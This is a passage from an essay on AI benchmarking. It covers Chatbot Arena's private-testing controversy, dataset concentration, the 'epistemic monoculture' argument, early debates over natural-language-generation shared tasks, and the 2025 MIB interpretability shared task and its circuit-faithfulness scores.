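On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. It seems well protected against contamination because its users keep asking new questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

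This is the same problem as with the 100 random guessers. To measure it, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. But that margin implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is legitimate.

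The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide, since they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the boost fades as new votes come in. LMArena also says that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some companies knew about the option.

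Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several versions in private. If they then release a model, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a sensible fix for scores inflated by luck, because the new votes are a fresh test. It does not help if a company has learned what Arena's voters like and trained its model to match, since the new voters will probably have the same preferences.

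Singh and colleagues tested for this by training a model on varying amounts of Arena data. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena's organisers reply that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one style of question without improving much in general.

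Companies can also choose which benchmarks to report, and no test, public or private, can correct for the results they leave out. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, find that developers now compare models mostly in press releases and company blog posts rather than in peer-reviewed papers, and that they highlight selected results there.

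### Why a private test set is not enough

Shortcuts seem to be a more serious problem than adaptive overfitting. On large tests in ordinary use, adaptive overfitting seems to have inflated scores by about a point of accuracy and rarely changed which model was ahead, though in theory it could do much more damage. Shortcuts let a classifier get two-thirds of a dataset right from only half of each item, and left a leading model doing worse than chance on simple sentences. Many of the studies that found little adaptive overfitting share authors, and they mostly cover classification with thousands of test items. A small interpretability benchmark could still suffer badly from adaptive overfitting.

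A private test set works by withholding feedback about particular items. But a method can learn a shortcut without that feedback, because the public training examples already contain the shortcut. If the organisers produce the private items in the same way, the shortcut will work on them too. Secrecy can also make the flaw harder to find, since Gururangan and colleagues discovered the giveaways by studying data that anyone could download.

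## Evidence on the diversity of methods

It is hard to check whether a common score draws every group to the same method, because nobody keeps a record of the methods each field has tried. Most of the evidence is indirect, and one of the most detailed studies counted datasets rather than methods.

### Fewer datasets from fewer places

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how unevenly machine learning papers are distributed across the available datasets. The researchers used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links papers to datasets and to tasks such as face recognition. Their analysis of concentration covered 133 tasks and 26,691 papers and included trends from 2015 to 2020.

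For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the number economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets and papers have used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n² × mean of x)

They multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each, has a corrected coefficient of 0.60, which was also the median across real tasks by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. The rise was smaller in language processing, and under some versions of the statistical model it is unclear whether concentration there rose.

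The popular datasets also came from few places. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses the team could trace. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with Koch, puts the total number of institutions at about 400. Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on a dataset made for that purpose.

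None of this measures the variety of methods. The organiser of a shared task hopes to see fifty different methods tested on one dataset, and Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration is healthy. But a method whose strengths don't show up on the dominant dataset may look worthless.

Popular datasets can also narrow the range of problems researchers study. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Wagstaff complains that the free dataset archive at the University of California, Irvine had tilted research towards classification and regression (predicting a category or a number). Baack and colleagues found that many benchmarks AI developers now highlight are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics.

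Newer studies cover more papers but answer the question less directly. *AgentExpt* (2025), which catalogued 108,825 AI papers, reports that the reuse rate of baselines has stayed above 70% in recent years. That could be a sign of narrowing, but critics of ad hoc comparisons had asked for such reuse. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that benchmark papers' share of the literature is growing, and that it grew faster after 2022. More benchmarks need not mean more variety in use, since the 2021 study found that researchers on most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but used the new ones less.

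Learning analytics, which studies data about students, is less concentrated. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found 172 different datasets in 204 papers. Several of the most reused datasets came from competitions or had won a prize, but a dataset used in only six papers could rank in the top twenty, and another prize-winning dataset was used in only one.

### The monoculture argument

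Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make the best-developed case that benchmarking narrowed AI research. They use "epistemic monoculture" to mean a field that has put nearly all its effort into one way of producing knowledge, which in AI is building ever larger neural networks. They argue that benchmarking produced both the field's rapid progress and its narrow focus.

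Shared-task competitions began in speech recognition, a field that had plenty of ideas and no accepted way to choose between them. In 1987 DARPA held a contest between two speech recognisers. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, used hand-written rules. The other, from BBN, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers the most probable words behind a recorded sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then won decisively the next year, when five more teams were invited.

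No single method dominated for the next 25 years. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular for a time. Koch and Peterson give two reasons. Data and computing power were scarce, so rival methods scored about equally well, and reviewers and theorists cared about more than accuracy. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made methods that learned from little data look good. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots.

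In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors on ImageNet by more than 10 percentage points. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) where the old one had 10,000, and it ran on graphics chips. From 2013, the number of publications on deep learning rose sharply while the number on other methods stayed flat, so the other methods' share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson think benchmarking reinforced the shift through its effect on careers. If researchers need a record score to publish somewhere good, their safest plan is to make a small change to the current record holder.

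Benchmarks were in place throughout the 25 years of variety, which is a problem for any simple version of this argument. Koch and Peterson themselves give much of the credit to chips, large datasets and the technology companies that owned both. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later preprint on the same history, describes a symbiosis in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made it harder to judge them in any other way.

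Evidence from other sciences also suggests that leaderboards were not the only cause. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers. Work using linear and logistic regression, the standard tools for estimating how one thing affects another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than its field. Much of the research in these domains has no leaderboard. Koch and Peterson would reply that AI's habits spread to other fields, and the publication counts fit that explanation too.

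Benchmarks also helped deep learning when it was unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma" around it. He thinks that without a striking result on a test everyone understood, acceptance might have taken many more years. Hidden Markov models benefited in a similar way in 1987. A common score therefore helps outsiders whose method already wins, but not those whose method needs another ten years of work. Neural networks were in that position in the early 2000s, when they were slow and difficult to train and most researchers preferred other methods.

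Koch and Peterson call it "unanswerable" whether monocultures are better or worse at producing knowledge. That may be true for science as a whole, but in particular contests we can often tell whether the winning method deserved to take over.

### When everyone copies the winner

Before 2020, CASP entrants used template searches, physical simulation, correlated mutations and, in later rounds, several kinds of neural network. By CASP15, in 2022, their methods were much less varied. DeepMind did not enter, but it had released AlphaFold's code the year before, and The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that the most successful participants built AlphaFold into their own systems. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," the computational biologist Yang Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. The main alternative, a type of model that treats protein sequences like text, performed much worse.

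Entrants appear to have adopted AlphaFold 2 because it was a better method. Its results in 2020 gave them strong reason to use it, and they still kept experimenting, notably on complexes of several protein chains.

When a field converges like this, every group inherits the same weaknesses. Predicting the structures of antibodies bound to their targets was one of AlphaFold's weak points, and methods still commonly failed at it two years later. Deep learning had no advantage for RNA in 2024, so a field that had abandoned its older methods would have done worse there.

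A score that favours one kind of method makes it harder to judge the winner. Machine translation moved from hand-written rules to statistics learned from collections of human translations, and for much of that period systems were scored with BLEU, which rewards a system for using the same runs of words as a human translator. A system trained on human translations tends to pick up their phrasing, while a rule-based system can translate correctly in other words and lose marks. Belz and Kilgarriff (2006), in *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*, report that researchers outside the statistical camp strongly disliked BLEU for this reason. They also credit statistical methods with turning translation from a backwater into perhaps the liveliest area of language processing. Both may be true, but if BLEU favoured statistical systems, its scores are poor evidence of how far ahead those systems were.

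Language processing next converged on pretrained models. This convergence is better justified, since those models also beat strong traditional entries in TREC's 2019 blind test.

Even so, teams still use methods other than the largest language models. EVALITA, a campaign for Italian language technology, drew 54 teams and 274 submissions to its 2026 round. When Cutugno, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) sorted the systems by type in *EVALITA 2026*, the most common were encoder-only models, which, like BERT, read a whole text and are usually trained to label it. Decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time as chatbots do, were less common. Some teams used symbolic rules, and several used older machine learning on hand-chosen linguistic features.

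The organisers conclude that their tasks were too hard to solve by simply prompting a large model. That may be right, but there are more mundane explanations. Many of the tasks asked for labels, which suit encoders, and 29 of the 35 participating institutions were academic, where the cost of running large models matters more. The breakdown also shows which methods teams entered, not which methods won. Encoder-only models are themselves pretrained neural networks, so their popularity does not amount to a return to the variety of the 1990s.

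### A field that argued about it first

Researchers in natural language generation, who build programs that turn data into text such as weather forecasts, argued about shared tasks before holding any. In 2006 their field was a lot like interpretability is now. It had many kinds of systems and few common datasets, and there was no agreed correct output because the same data can support many good texts.

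Belz and Kilgarriff argued for shared tasks in a field they described as shrinking, isolated from the rest of language processing, and producing results that did not build on one another. Elsewhere, they argued, shared tasks had brought in newcomers and led to rapid progress. They also drew lessons from SEMEVAL, a 1994 plan to test whether programs could interpret meaning. It never became a shared task, largely because it was too ambitious and people with different theories could not agree. To avoid this, they suggested using inputs and outputs that already exist in the world, such as sensor readings and the fault reports engineers write from them, so that each group could use whatever internal representation it liked. They thought human judges would have to do the scoring for the time being.

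Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition?*, gave eight reasons for caution about holding such a competition in natural language generation. Some were practical, such as who would pay, and others concerned the lack of a correct answer. They argued that systems built for different purposes cannot sensibly share a score, and that requiring a single right output would distort the task until the result was pointless. They pointed to Communicator, a DARPA programme on spoken dialogue in which NIST had evaluated nine systems on the same task. Many people felt that the field had learned almost nothing from it about building better systems.

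Their last objection, under the heading "Stifling science", is the most relevant to interpretability. To compare systems, organisers must fix the form of the input, and any fixed form limits which theories people can test. Some researchers, for instance, thought that a generator needs information about which parts of a sentence are new to the reader. If the standard input omits this information, they can't test their theory, but including it shuts out groups whose systems can't supply it. An interpretability contest that accepted only circuits would similarly exclude a group that believed the behaviour was spread too widely through the network for any small circuit to explain.

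The US National Science Foundation funded a meeting on the question in April 2007. In the position papers, *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007), Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen reported that colleagues in text retrieval thought TREC had kept academics in the late 1990s working on problems that did not allow for algorithms like Google's, which rank a page by the links to it. This is hearsay, but there is a real danger that a contest will draw people away from a problem that turns out to matter more. Reiter still wanted to try some tasks as one-off exercises with several measures, partly because that would make it harder to say who had won. Belz thought the risk was small because tasks that fail to inspire people tend to "quietly go away".

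In another proposal from the same collection, a system would guide a person through a virtual world with written instructions, and the organisers would record whether the person completed the task and how long it took. This would remove the need for an answer key of ideal instructions, and each system could represent the world internally in any way.

The field went ahead with shared tasks, and from 2007 to 2009 the TUNA tasks covered one small part of generation, producing a phrase that picks out one object among several. Reiter had suggested this topic because groups in at least six countries were already working on it. The narrow scope avoided most of the quarrel about inputs, but it also limited what the results could show about generation as a whole. Mellish and Scott had warned in *NLG Evaluation* in 2007 that the most useful shared tasks were not necessarily the easiest to run. Broader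 tasks came later, including E2E, which compared systems trained to generate text directly from data. Its organisers released every system's output along with the human ratings, so that others could study the scoring as well as the systems.

Scott and Moore turned out to be right about metrics. Sixteen years after the first tasks, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, still found many known flaws in how the field evaluates generated text, and wrote that improved methods rarely come into wide use. Shared tasks had not been enough to fix the metrics. It is harder to say whether the tasks stifled other theories, because neural networks spread through all of language processing in the 2010s and would probably have taken over generation even without the tasks.

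### No field to compare with

Language generation before 2007 is one of the closest examples on record of a modern field without shared tasks, and by Belz and Kilgarriff's account it had variety but little collective progress. Koch and Peterson describe AI before 1987 similarly. Both cases suggest that variety helps little if nobody can tell which ideas work. But neither is a fair comparison for a field that adopted benchmarks early. Language generation had gone without shared tasks partly because its outputs are hard to score, which would have slowed progress anyway, and AI before 1987 had far less data and much slower computers.

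Publication counts also leave out work that people abandoned or never began, such as an idea that a student drops after seeing it score five points below the record. The counts show that support vector machines lost ground to neural networks after 2013, but they don't show whether ten more years of work on the alternatives, with the money and chips that neural networks received, would have produced an equally accurate method that was easier to understand.

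## Interpretability shared tasks held so far

Interpretability researchers have organised very few shared tasks. In one, at the SaTML machine learning conference in 2024, entrants tried to find triggers planted in an image classifier. BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language-processing systems, ran the main one for language models in 2025, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues. Four teams entered. The results allowed some useful comparisons between methods, but on one of the two main scores the best entries won by exaggerating the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

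### Tasks, models and hidden test items

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, entrants identify the parts of a model that carry out a task. In the causal variable track, they submit a function that transforms the model's activations into features (a featurizer) and state which of those features represent a particular concept.

Both tracks use four tasks: indirect object identification (the sentence about Mary, John and the apple), adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two because researchers had already studied them heavily. They chose the other two because almost nobody had studied them, so methods could not score well just by being tuned to the familiar ones. The causal variable track also uses RAVEL, a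 set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

The models range from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion), with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 in between. For each model, the organisers concentrated on tasks it usually gets right. GPT-2, for example, answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so there would be little point in looking for the mechanism that produces its correct answers.

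Every item comes with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement values for patching, so that all entrants are answering the same question.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants could download training, validation and public test items, but only the organisers could score entries on the private test set. The name task has 1,000 private items, with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. The multiple-choice task has only 50, far below the minimum of 10,000 suggested in the study of Kaggle competitions.

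According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call for entries went out on 14 May, results were due on 1 August, and teams could make at most two leaderboard submissions a week. A team could therefore have seen its private scores about 22 times. On a large test, that is too few for the attacks Blum and Hardt describe to distort scores much, but with 50 items even a single score is noisy.

### Two scores for a circuit

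Both circuit scores start from the faithfulness ratio, which is 1 when the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. A circuit's faithfulness depends on how much of the model it includes, so MIB compares whole families of circuits. An entrant can submit an importance score for every edge, meaning every connection between two components. The organisers then build nine circuits from the top-ranked edges, keeping between 0.1% and 50% of the total. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

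CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The first, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The organisers estimate both from the measured sizes with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at each pair of neighbouring sizes and multiplies by the distance between those sizes.

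Suppose faithfulness is 0 with no edges, 1.2 with half of them and 1 with all of them. Then CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1)/2 = 0.85. The distances from 1 are 1, 0.2 and 0, so CMD is 0.5 × (1 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35. If the half-size circuit had matched the model exactly, with a faithfulness of 1, CPR would have been 0.75 and CMD 0.25. A faithfulness above 1 therefore improves CPR, for which higher is better, but worsens CMD, for which lower is better.

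Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, and CPR measures how well a method does this. Others wanted to account for everything the model does on the task, including components that push it towards the wrong answer, and CMD suits this goal better.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. The measured sizes cluster near zero, so under the trapezoidal rule the circuit with half the edges contributes 40% of the total weight. The four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together contribute about 1.4%. A researcher who hopes to understand a circuit by reading it would care much more about the small ones.

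### Swapping one concept at a time

To score a featurizer, the organisers need a hypothesis about how the model does the task. They write it as a small program with named variables. For two-digit addition, the program adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens digits and the carry.

Of the prompts "17+25=" and "30+47=", only the first needs a carry. If the program runs on 17+25 with its carry variable set to 0, the value from 30+47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The organisers make the corresponding change in the language model. They run it on "17+25=", use the featurizer to convert one activation into features, replace only the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from "30+47=", and convert the result back into an activation. If the model now answers 32, the program predicted its answer correctly. Researchers call this an interchange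 intervention, and the score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model and the program agree.

The test is demanding because it penalises copying too much as well as too little. An entrant who copied the whole activation might also copy the other digits and get 77. But it tests the featurizer and the hypothesis together, so a low score may mean that the featurizer missed the variable or that the model doesn't use such a variable at all. The organisers also have to think of the variable beforehand, so the track measures how well a method finds a known concept, not whether it can discover an unexpected one.

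### What the baselines showed

Before the competition, Mueller and colleagues ran existing methods. On circuits, EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. Measuring each edge's effect exactly takes a separate run of the model, which is impractical for large models with many edges. EAP-IG-inputs estimates all the effects together from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to tiny changes. It makes several estimates along a path between the two prompts to improve accuracy. On the name task, its CMD was 0.04 or lower for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking of edges.

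Exact measurement did not always give the best result. For Qwen on the name task, its CMD was 0.49, worse than the 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the exact method is so slow. They add that a deeper problem is that overwriting edges one at a time does not show the effect of overwriting many together.

In the other track, the best baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in activation space from examples of what the hypothesised program would do. The other baselines used existing features, such as individual neurons or features from public SAEs, and learned only which ones to swap. On the easier science questions with Gemma-2, swapping the answer letter worked 88% of the time with DAS, 82% with neurons and 70% with SAE features, averaged over layers.

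DAS was the only method that could fit its features to the variable, so its lead is unsurprising. The comparison between SAEs and neurons is fairer, because both used the same procedure to choose features. On nearly every variable, SAE features were no better than neurons, although many researchers had adopted SAEs because neurons seemed hard to interpret. A researcher who publishes a new kind of SAE has little reason to look for this result. SAEs may still be useful for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, which the benchmark does not test.

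No method found the carry variable in Gemma-2, where scores were at chance level, and the methods found only faint signs of it in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues say the models may add numbers in some other way, or may store the carry in a form that the baselines could not find.

### The 2025 circuit results

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and one team submitted two methods to the causal variable track. The three circuit reports share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025; Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025).

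Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry, a hybrid ensemble, averaged the edge scores from three quick gradient-based methods and a slower one, edge pruning, which learns which edges in a model are unnecessary. The team initialized edge pruning with the scores from EAP-IG-inputs.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual edge scores but changed how they picked edges. Some edges seemed to help the model on one sample of the training data and hurt it on another. In GPT-2 on the name task, the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign across ten samples. The team filtered out unstable edges, and also tried reserving a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. They then replaced the standard procedure, which adds edges one after another, with an optimiser that searches for the best valid combination. The optimiser found circuits with much higher total scores, but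 these were not much more faithful, so the edge scores are probably a poor guide to what the edges do together.

Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges.

The table gives private-set results for the three model-task pairs that most circuit entries covered. The baseline figures come from Mondorf and colleagues and the rest from the organisers.

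| Method | CPR: names, GPT-2 | CPR: names, Qwen | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen | CMD: names, GPT-2 | CMD: names, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Edge filtering and optimiser | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. They single out ensembling for its high CPR and the filtering of unstable edges for its low CMD. The CPR results support ensembling, since the hybrid entry led on all three pairs. That entry's CMD averaged 0.03 over the same pairs, which only tied with the baseline.

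The case for filtering is weaker than the organisers' summary suggests. Their results tables give private-set scores for the entries, but the baseline figures match those Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test set. Against the private-set baseline, the filtering entry was no better on any of the three pairs. Filtering may have helped elsewhere, since it alone raised CPR on all six pairs in the team's validation experiments, but it worsened CMD on one of them from 0.03 to 0.28.

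Path scoring did well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen. On the name task, its CPR with Qwen was 0.35, not far above the roughly 0.25 that a random ranking gets. GPT-2 on the name task is the field's most familiar test case, so a method tested only there could easily have looked successful.

The competition also showed that comparisons between separate papers can be unreliable. On the public test for GPT-2 and the name task, Mueller and colleagues' EAP-IG-inputs baseline had a CPR of 1.85, while Nikankin and colleagues got 2.49 for what appears to be the same method. The difference is larger than the hybrid ensemble's lead on the private test, and probably comes from details such as how each group turned edge scores into circuits. Mondorf and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the published baselines either. Central scoring avoids most of these discrepancies because one organiser runs the same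 evaluation on every entry.

### Circuits that outdo the model

A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the ensemble's circuits had 2.43 times the faithfulness of a circuit that exactly matches the intact model's performance. Suppose the intact model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one, and 4 points below it when every component has been overwritten. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2.43 would score the right name about 15 points above the wrong one.

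This can happen because some components work against the right answer. GPT-2, for instance, has attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that lower the score of the correct name. A circuit that leaves out these heads may be useful to someone who wants to know which components help the model reach the right answer. But it misdescribes the model's behaviour, because the full model favours that answer much less strongly.

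A family of circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. The top entries in the CPR ranking score well above that, and the gap has grown since the competition because the leaderboard stayed open to new submissions. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the next-highest entry.

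Their method, MAttr, learns a ranking of components. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, keeps that many of the top-ranked components and partly or wholly overwrites the rest. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model favors the right answer more strongly. In their MIB experiments, CPR also measures this preference, so the method trains almost directly on the benchmark's score. The private test set does not prevent this, since a circuit that exaggerates the preference on the public prompts will also exaggerate it on the private ones.

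Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. They propose compactness, which measures only how often the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, not by how much. It also spaces circuit sizes logarithmically to give small circuits more weight. They report that MAttr also does well on compactness and that its rankings carry over to related tasks, so exaggerated score gaps do not explain all of its success.

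A month later, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, showed that MAttr's circuits overshoot substantially for GPT-2 on the name task. They argue that faithfulness is incomplete even without overshoot, because it measures whether a circuit can do the task and not whether the model depends on it. Their "kill" score overwrites the circuit and leaves everything else alone:

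kill = (m(full model) − m(circuit overwritten)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

As in the faithfulness ratio, m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and "nothing" means that every component has been overwritten. In the same invented model, if overwriting the circuit shifts the preference from 4 points for the right name to 2 points for the wrong one, kill is (4 + 2) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A circuit could score well on kill just because it contains components that the model needs for everything, so another score, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

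Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give an example of why ranking components one at a time goes wrong. GPT-2 has main heads that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over when someone disables the main ones. When the researchers scored each group by the effect of overwriting it, the main heads scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When they also held various later components at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

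Their own method, JuntaLearner, accounts for such interactions. On MIB's public test it beat MAttr's released circuits on kill, net and CMD, but they do not list CPR among its wins. Both groups introduced a new measure alongside a new method that does well on it. This makes it hard to tell whether a method is better in general, though the practice is understandable when the old measures have known faults.

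Other researchers report only the score that suits their purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* reports CMD for a method called RelP, which was best on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and second-best on the other two. It takes the other methods' results from the original MIB paper. Because a circuit can do well on one of MIB's two circuit scores but not the other, "best on MIB" means little unless the writer names the score.

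### The winning featurizers

The single team in the causal variable track entered two extensions of DAS. One added a small neural network to the training process so that features could combine in more complicated ways. The simpler one added only a function that squashes large values. Both improved clearly on DAS for the facts about cities in Llama-3.1:

| Variable | DAS | Simpler extension | Extension with a small network |
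|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language | 63 | 72 | 72 |

The figures are interchange intervention accuracies in per cent, averaged over layers. The gains are large, although the baseline score has also risen. DAS scored 69 on continents with the same model in the first version of the MIB paper, 6 points less than in the competition's results. On the carry variable, the simpler extension scored 53 and DAS 54, so the new method did not help with the problem that the baselines had failed to solve.

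Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may find features that are not in the model, and other researchers have proved that a sufficiently flexible one can fit almost any hypothesis. Such a featurizer could score well by computing the answer itself. For example, suppose the activation contains only the name of a city, and the featurizer learns from its training examples which continent each city is on. Swapping the "continent" feature could then change the model's answer correctly, even if the model never represented continents separately at that point.

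The organisers say the small network was active only during training, so the final featurizer may be less flexible than this worst case. The simpler extension did about as well, which suggests the gains did not depend on the extra flexibility. But the competition had no test that could settle the matter, and Arad and colleagues call for more validation and controls.

### EXPLAINITA

Another shared task, EXPLAINITA, tried to score natural-language explanations. It was planned as a two-part task at EVALITA 2026, the Italian evaluation campaign. Entrants had to explain the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model for Italian.

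In the first, entrants received the tokens that activated a feature, along with the surrounding text, and described the concept behind them. The organisers would compare each description with a human-written one using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. In the second, entrants received a description and a set of example texts and had to predict which texts activated the feature. The organisers would rank these entries by accuracy.

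Scoring by similarity can reward wrong explanations and penalize correct ones. If the human wrote "names of cities in northern Italy", then "names of cities in southern Italy" would probably score well, although it makes the wrong prediction for every example. A correct explanation in unusual words could score worse. The human description may also be mistaken, and then an entrant who understood the feature better would lose marks. The second part is more robust because it checks predictions against what the feature does, but it tests how well entrants judge explanations, not how well they produce them.

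Entrants could use commercial models such as GPT or Claude during development but not in their final systems. They could submit any number of runs but had to name one as their main entry before seeing the ranking, so a team could not win by picking its luckiest run.

EVALITA's evaluation period was originally scheduled for 3–17 November 2025 but moved to 27 November–4 December. On 28 November, Bondielli (2025) announced in *Evaluation window is open for EXPLAINITA @ EVALITA 2026* that submissions were open.

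The published EVALITA proceedings do not include EXPLAINITA. In their overview of the campaign, Cutugno and colleagues say that EVALITA accepted eleven tasks and that one organising team, which they do not name, withdrew, leaving ten. The withdrawn task was very likely EXPLAINITA, but this is inferred from its absence, and neither the overview nor the contents list gives a reason for the withdrawal. The task may have had too few entrants, or the organisers may have had practical problems unrelated to interpretability.

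### Who took part

Only four teams entered, and they were not all independent. Eight of the nine people who wrote the ensemble paper were also on the team that entered the featurizers. Arad and Belinkov, who helped to organise the competition, were on the team that filtered edges. Their names are on the paper, so the connection was public, but respondents to the survey of language-processing tasks were divided over organisers competing in their own tasks. Counting the ensemble and featurizer teams as one group and excluding the organisers' team leaves two outside groups.

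Established campaigns are much larger than interpretability shared tasks. TREC had 46 groups in 2023, a recent low, and CASP had 110 in 2024. Other new or specialised tasks are a fairer comparison. DARPA's 1987 speech contest had two entrants, and the field still learned something important from it. In EVALITA's 2026 round, the most popular task had 18 teams, the least popular had one, and two others had two each.

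The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop received 99 submissions. According to its proceedings (BlackboxNLP, 2025), it accepted 28 full papers and 26 abstracts but only three shared-task reports. Lack of interest in interpretability therefore does not explain why there were so few shared-task reports.

The deadline came eleven weeks after the call, which may have discouraged people from entering. The computing required was probably another obstacle. To make entry easier, the organisers let teams submit results for only some of the models and tasks, and two of the three circuit teams tested only the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues mention memory limits and a shortage of GPUs before the deadline as possible reasons. The missing results make the entries harder to compare, and nobody knows whether the ensemble's advantage on CPR would hold for Llama-3.1.

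The entries were also fairly similar. Both the ensemble and the filtering method built on the benchmark's best baseline, and both featurizers extended DAS. This is weak evidence that the competition narrowed anyone's choices, because there were so few teams and building on a baseline is the quickest way to meet a tight deadline. The more original circuit methods of 2026, MAttr and JuntaLearner, came from researchers who used MIB as an ordinary benchmark after the competition. So far MIB has probably had more influence as a benchmark than as a competition.

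### A challenge without a leaderboard

The BlackboxNLP (2026) reproducibility challenge invited participants to choose a recent interpretability paper and test how well its findings hold up. They could compare its method with stronger baselines, remove parts of the method to see which ones mattered, try it on other models and tasks, or evaluate it differently. Submissions were due at the end of July, before the workshop in Budapest in late October.

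The BlackboxNLP organisers explain this change in the call for papers for the whole workshop. Popular methods had produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and some well-known findings seemed to hold only for particular datasets or models. The organisers also acknowledge that this kind of checking is hard to publish.

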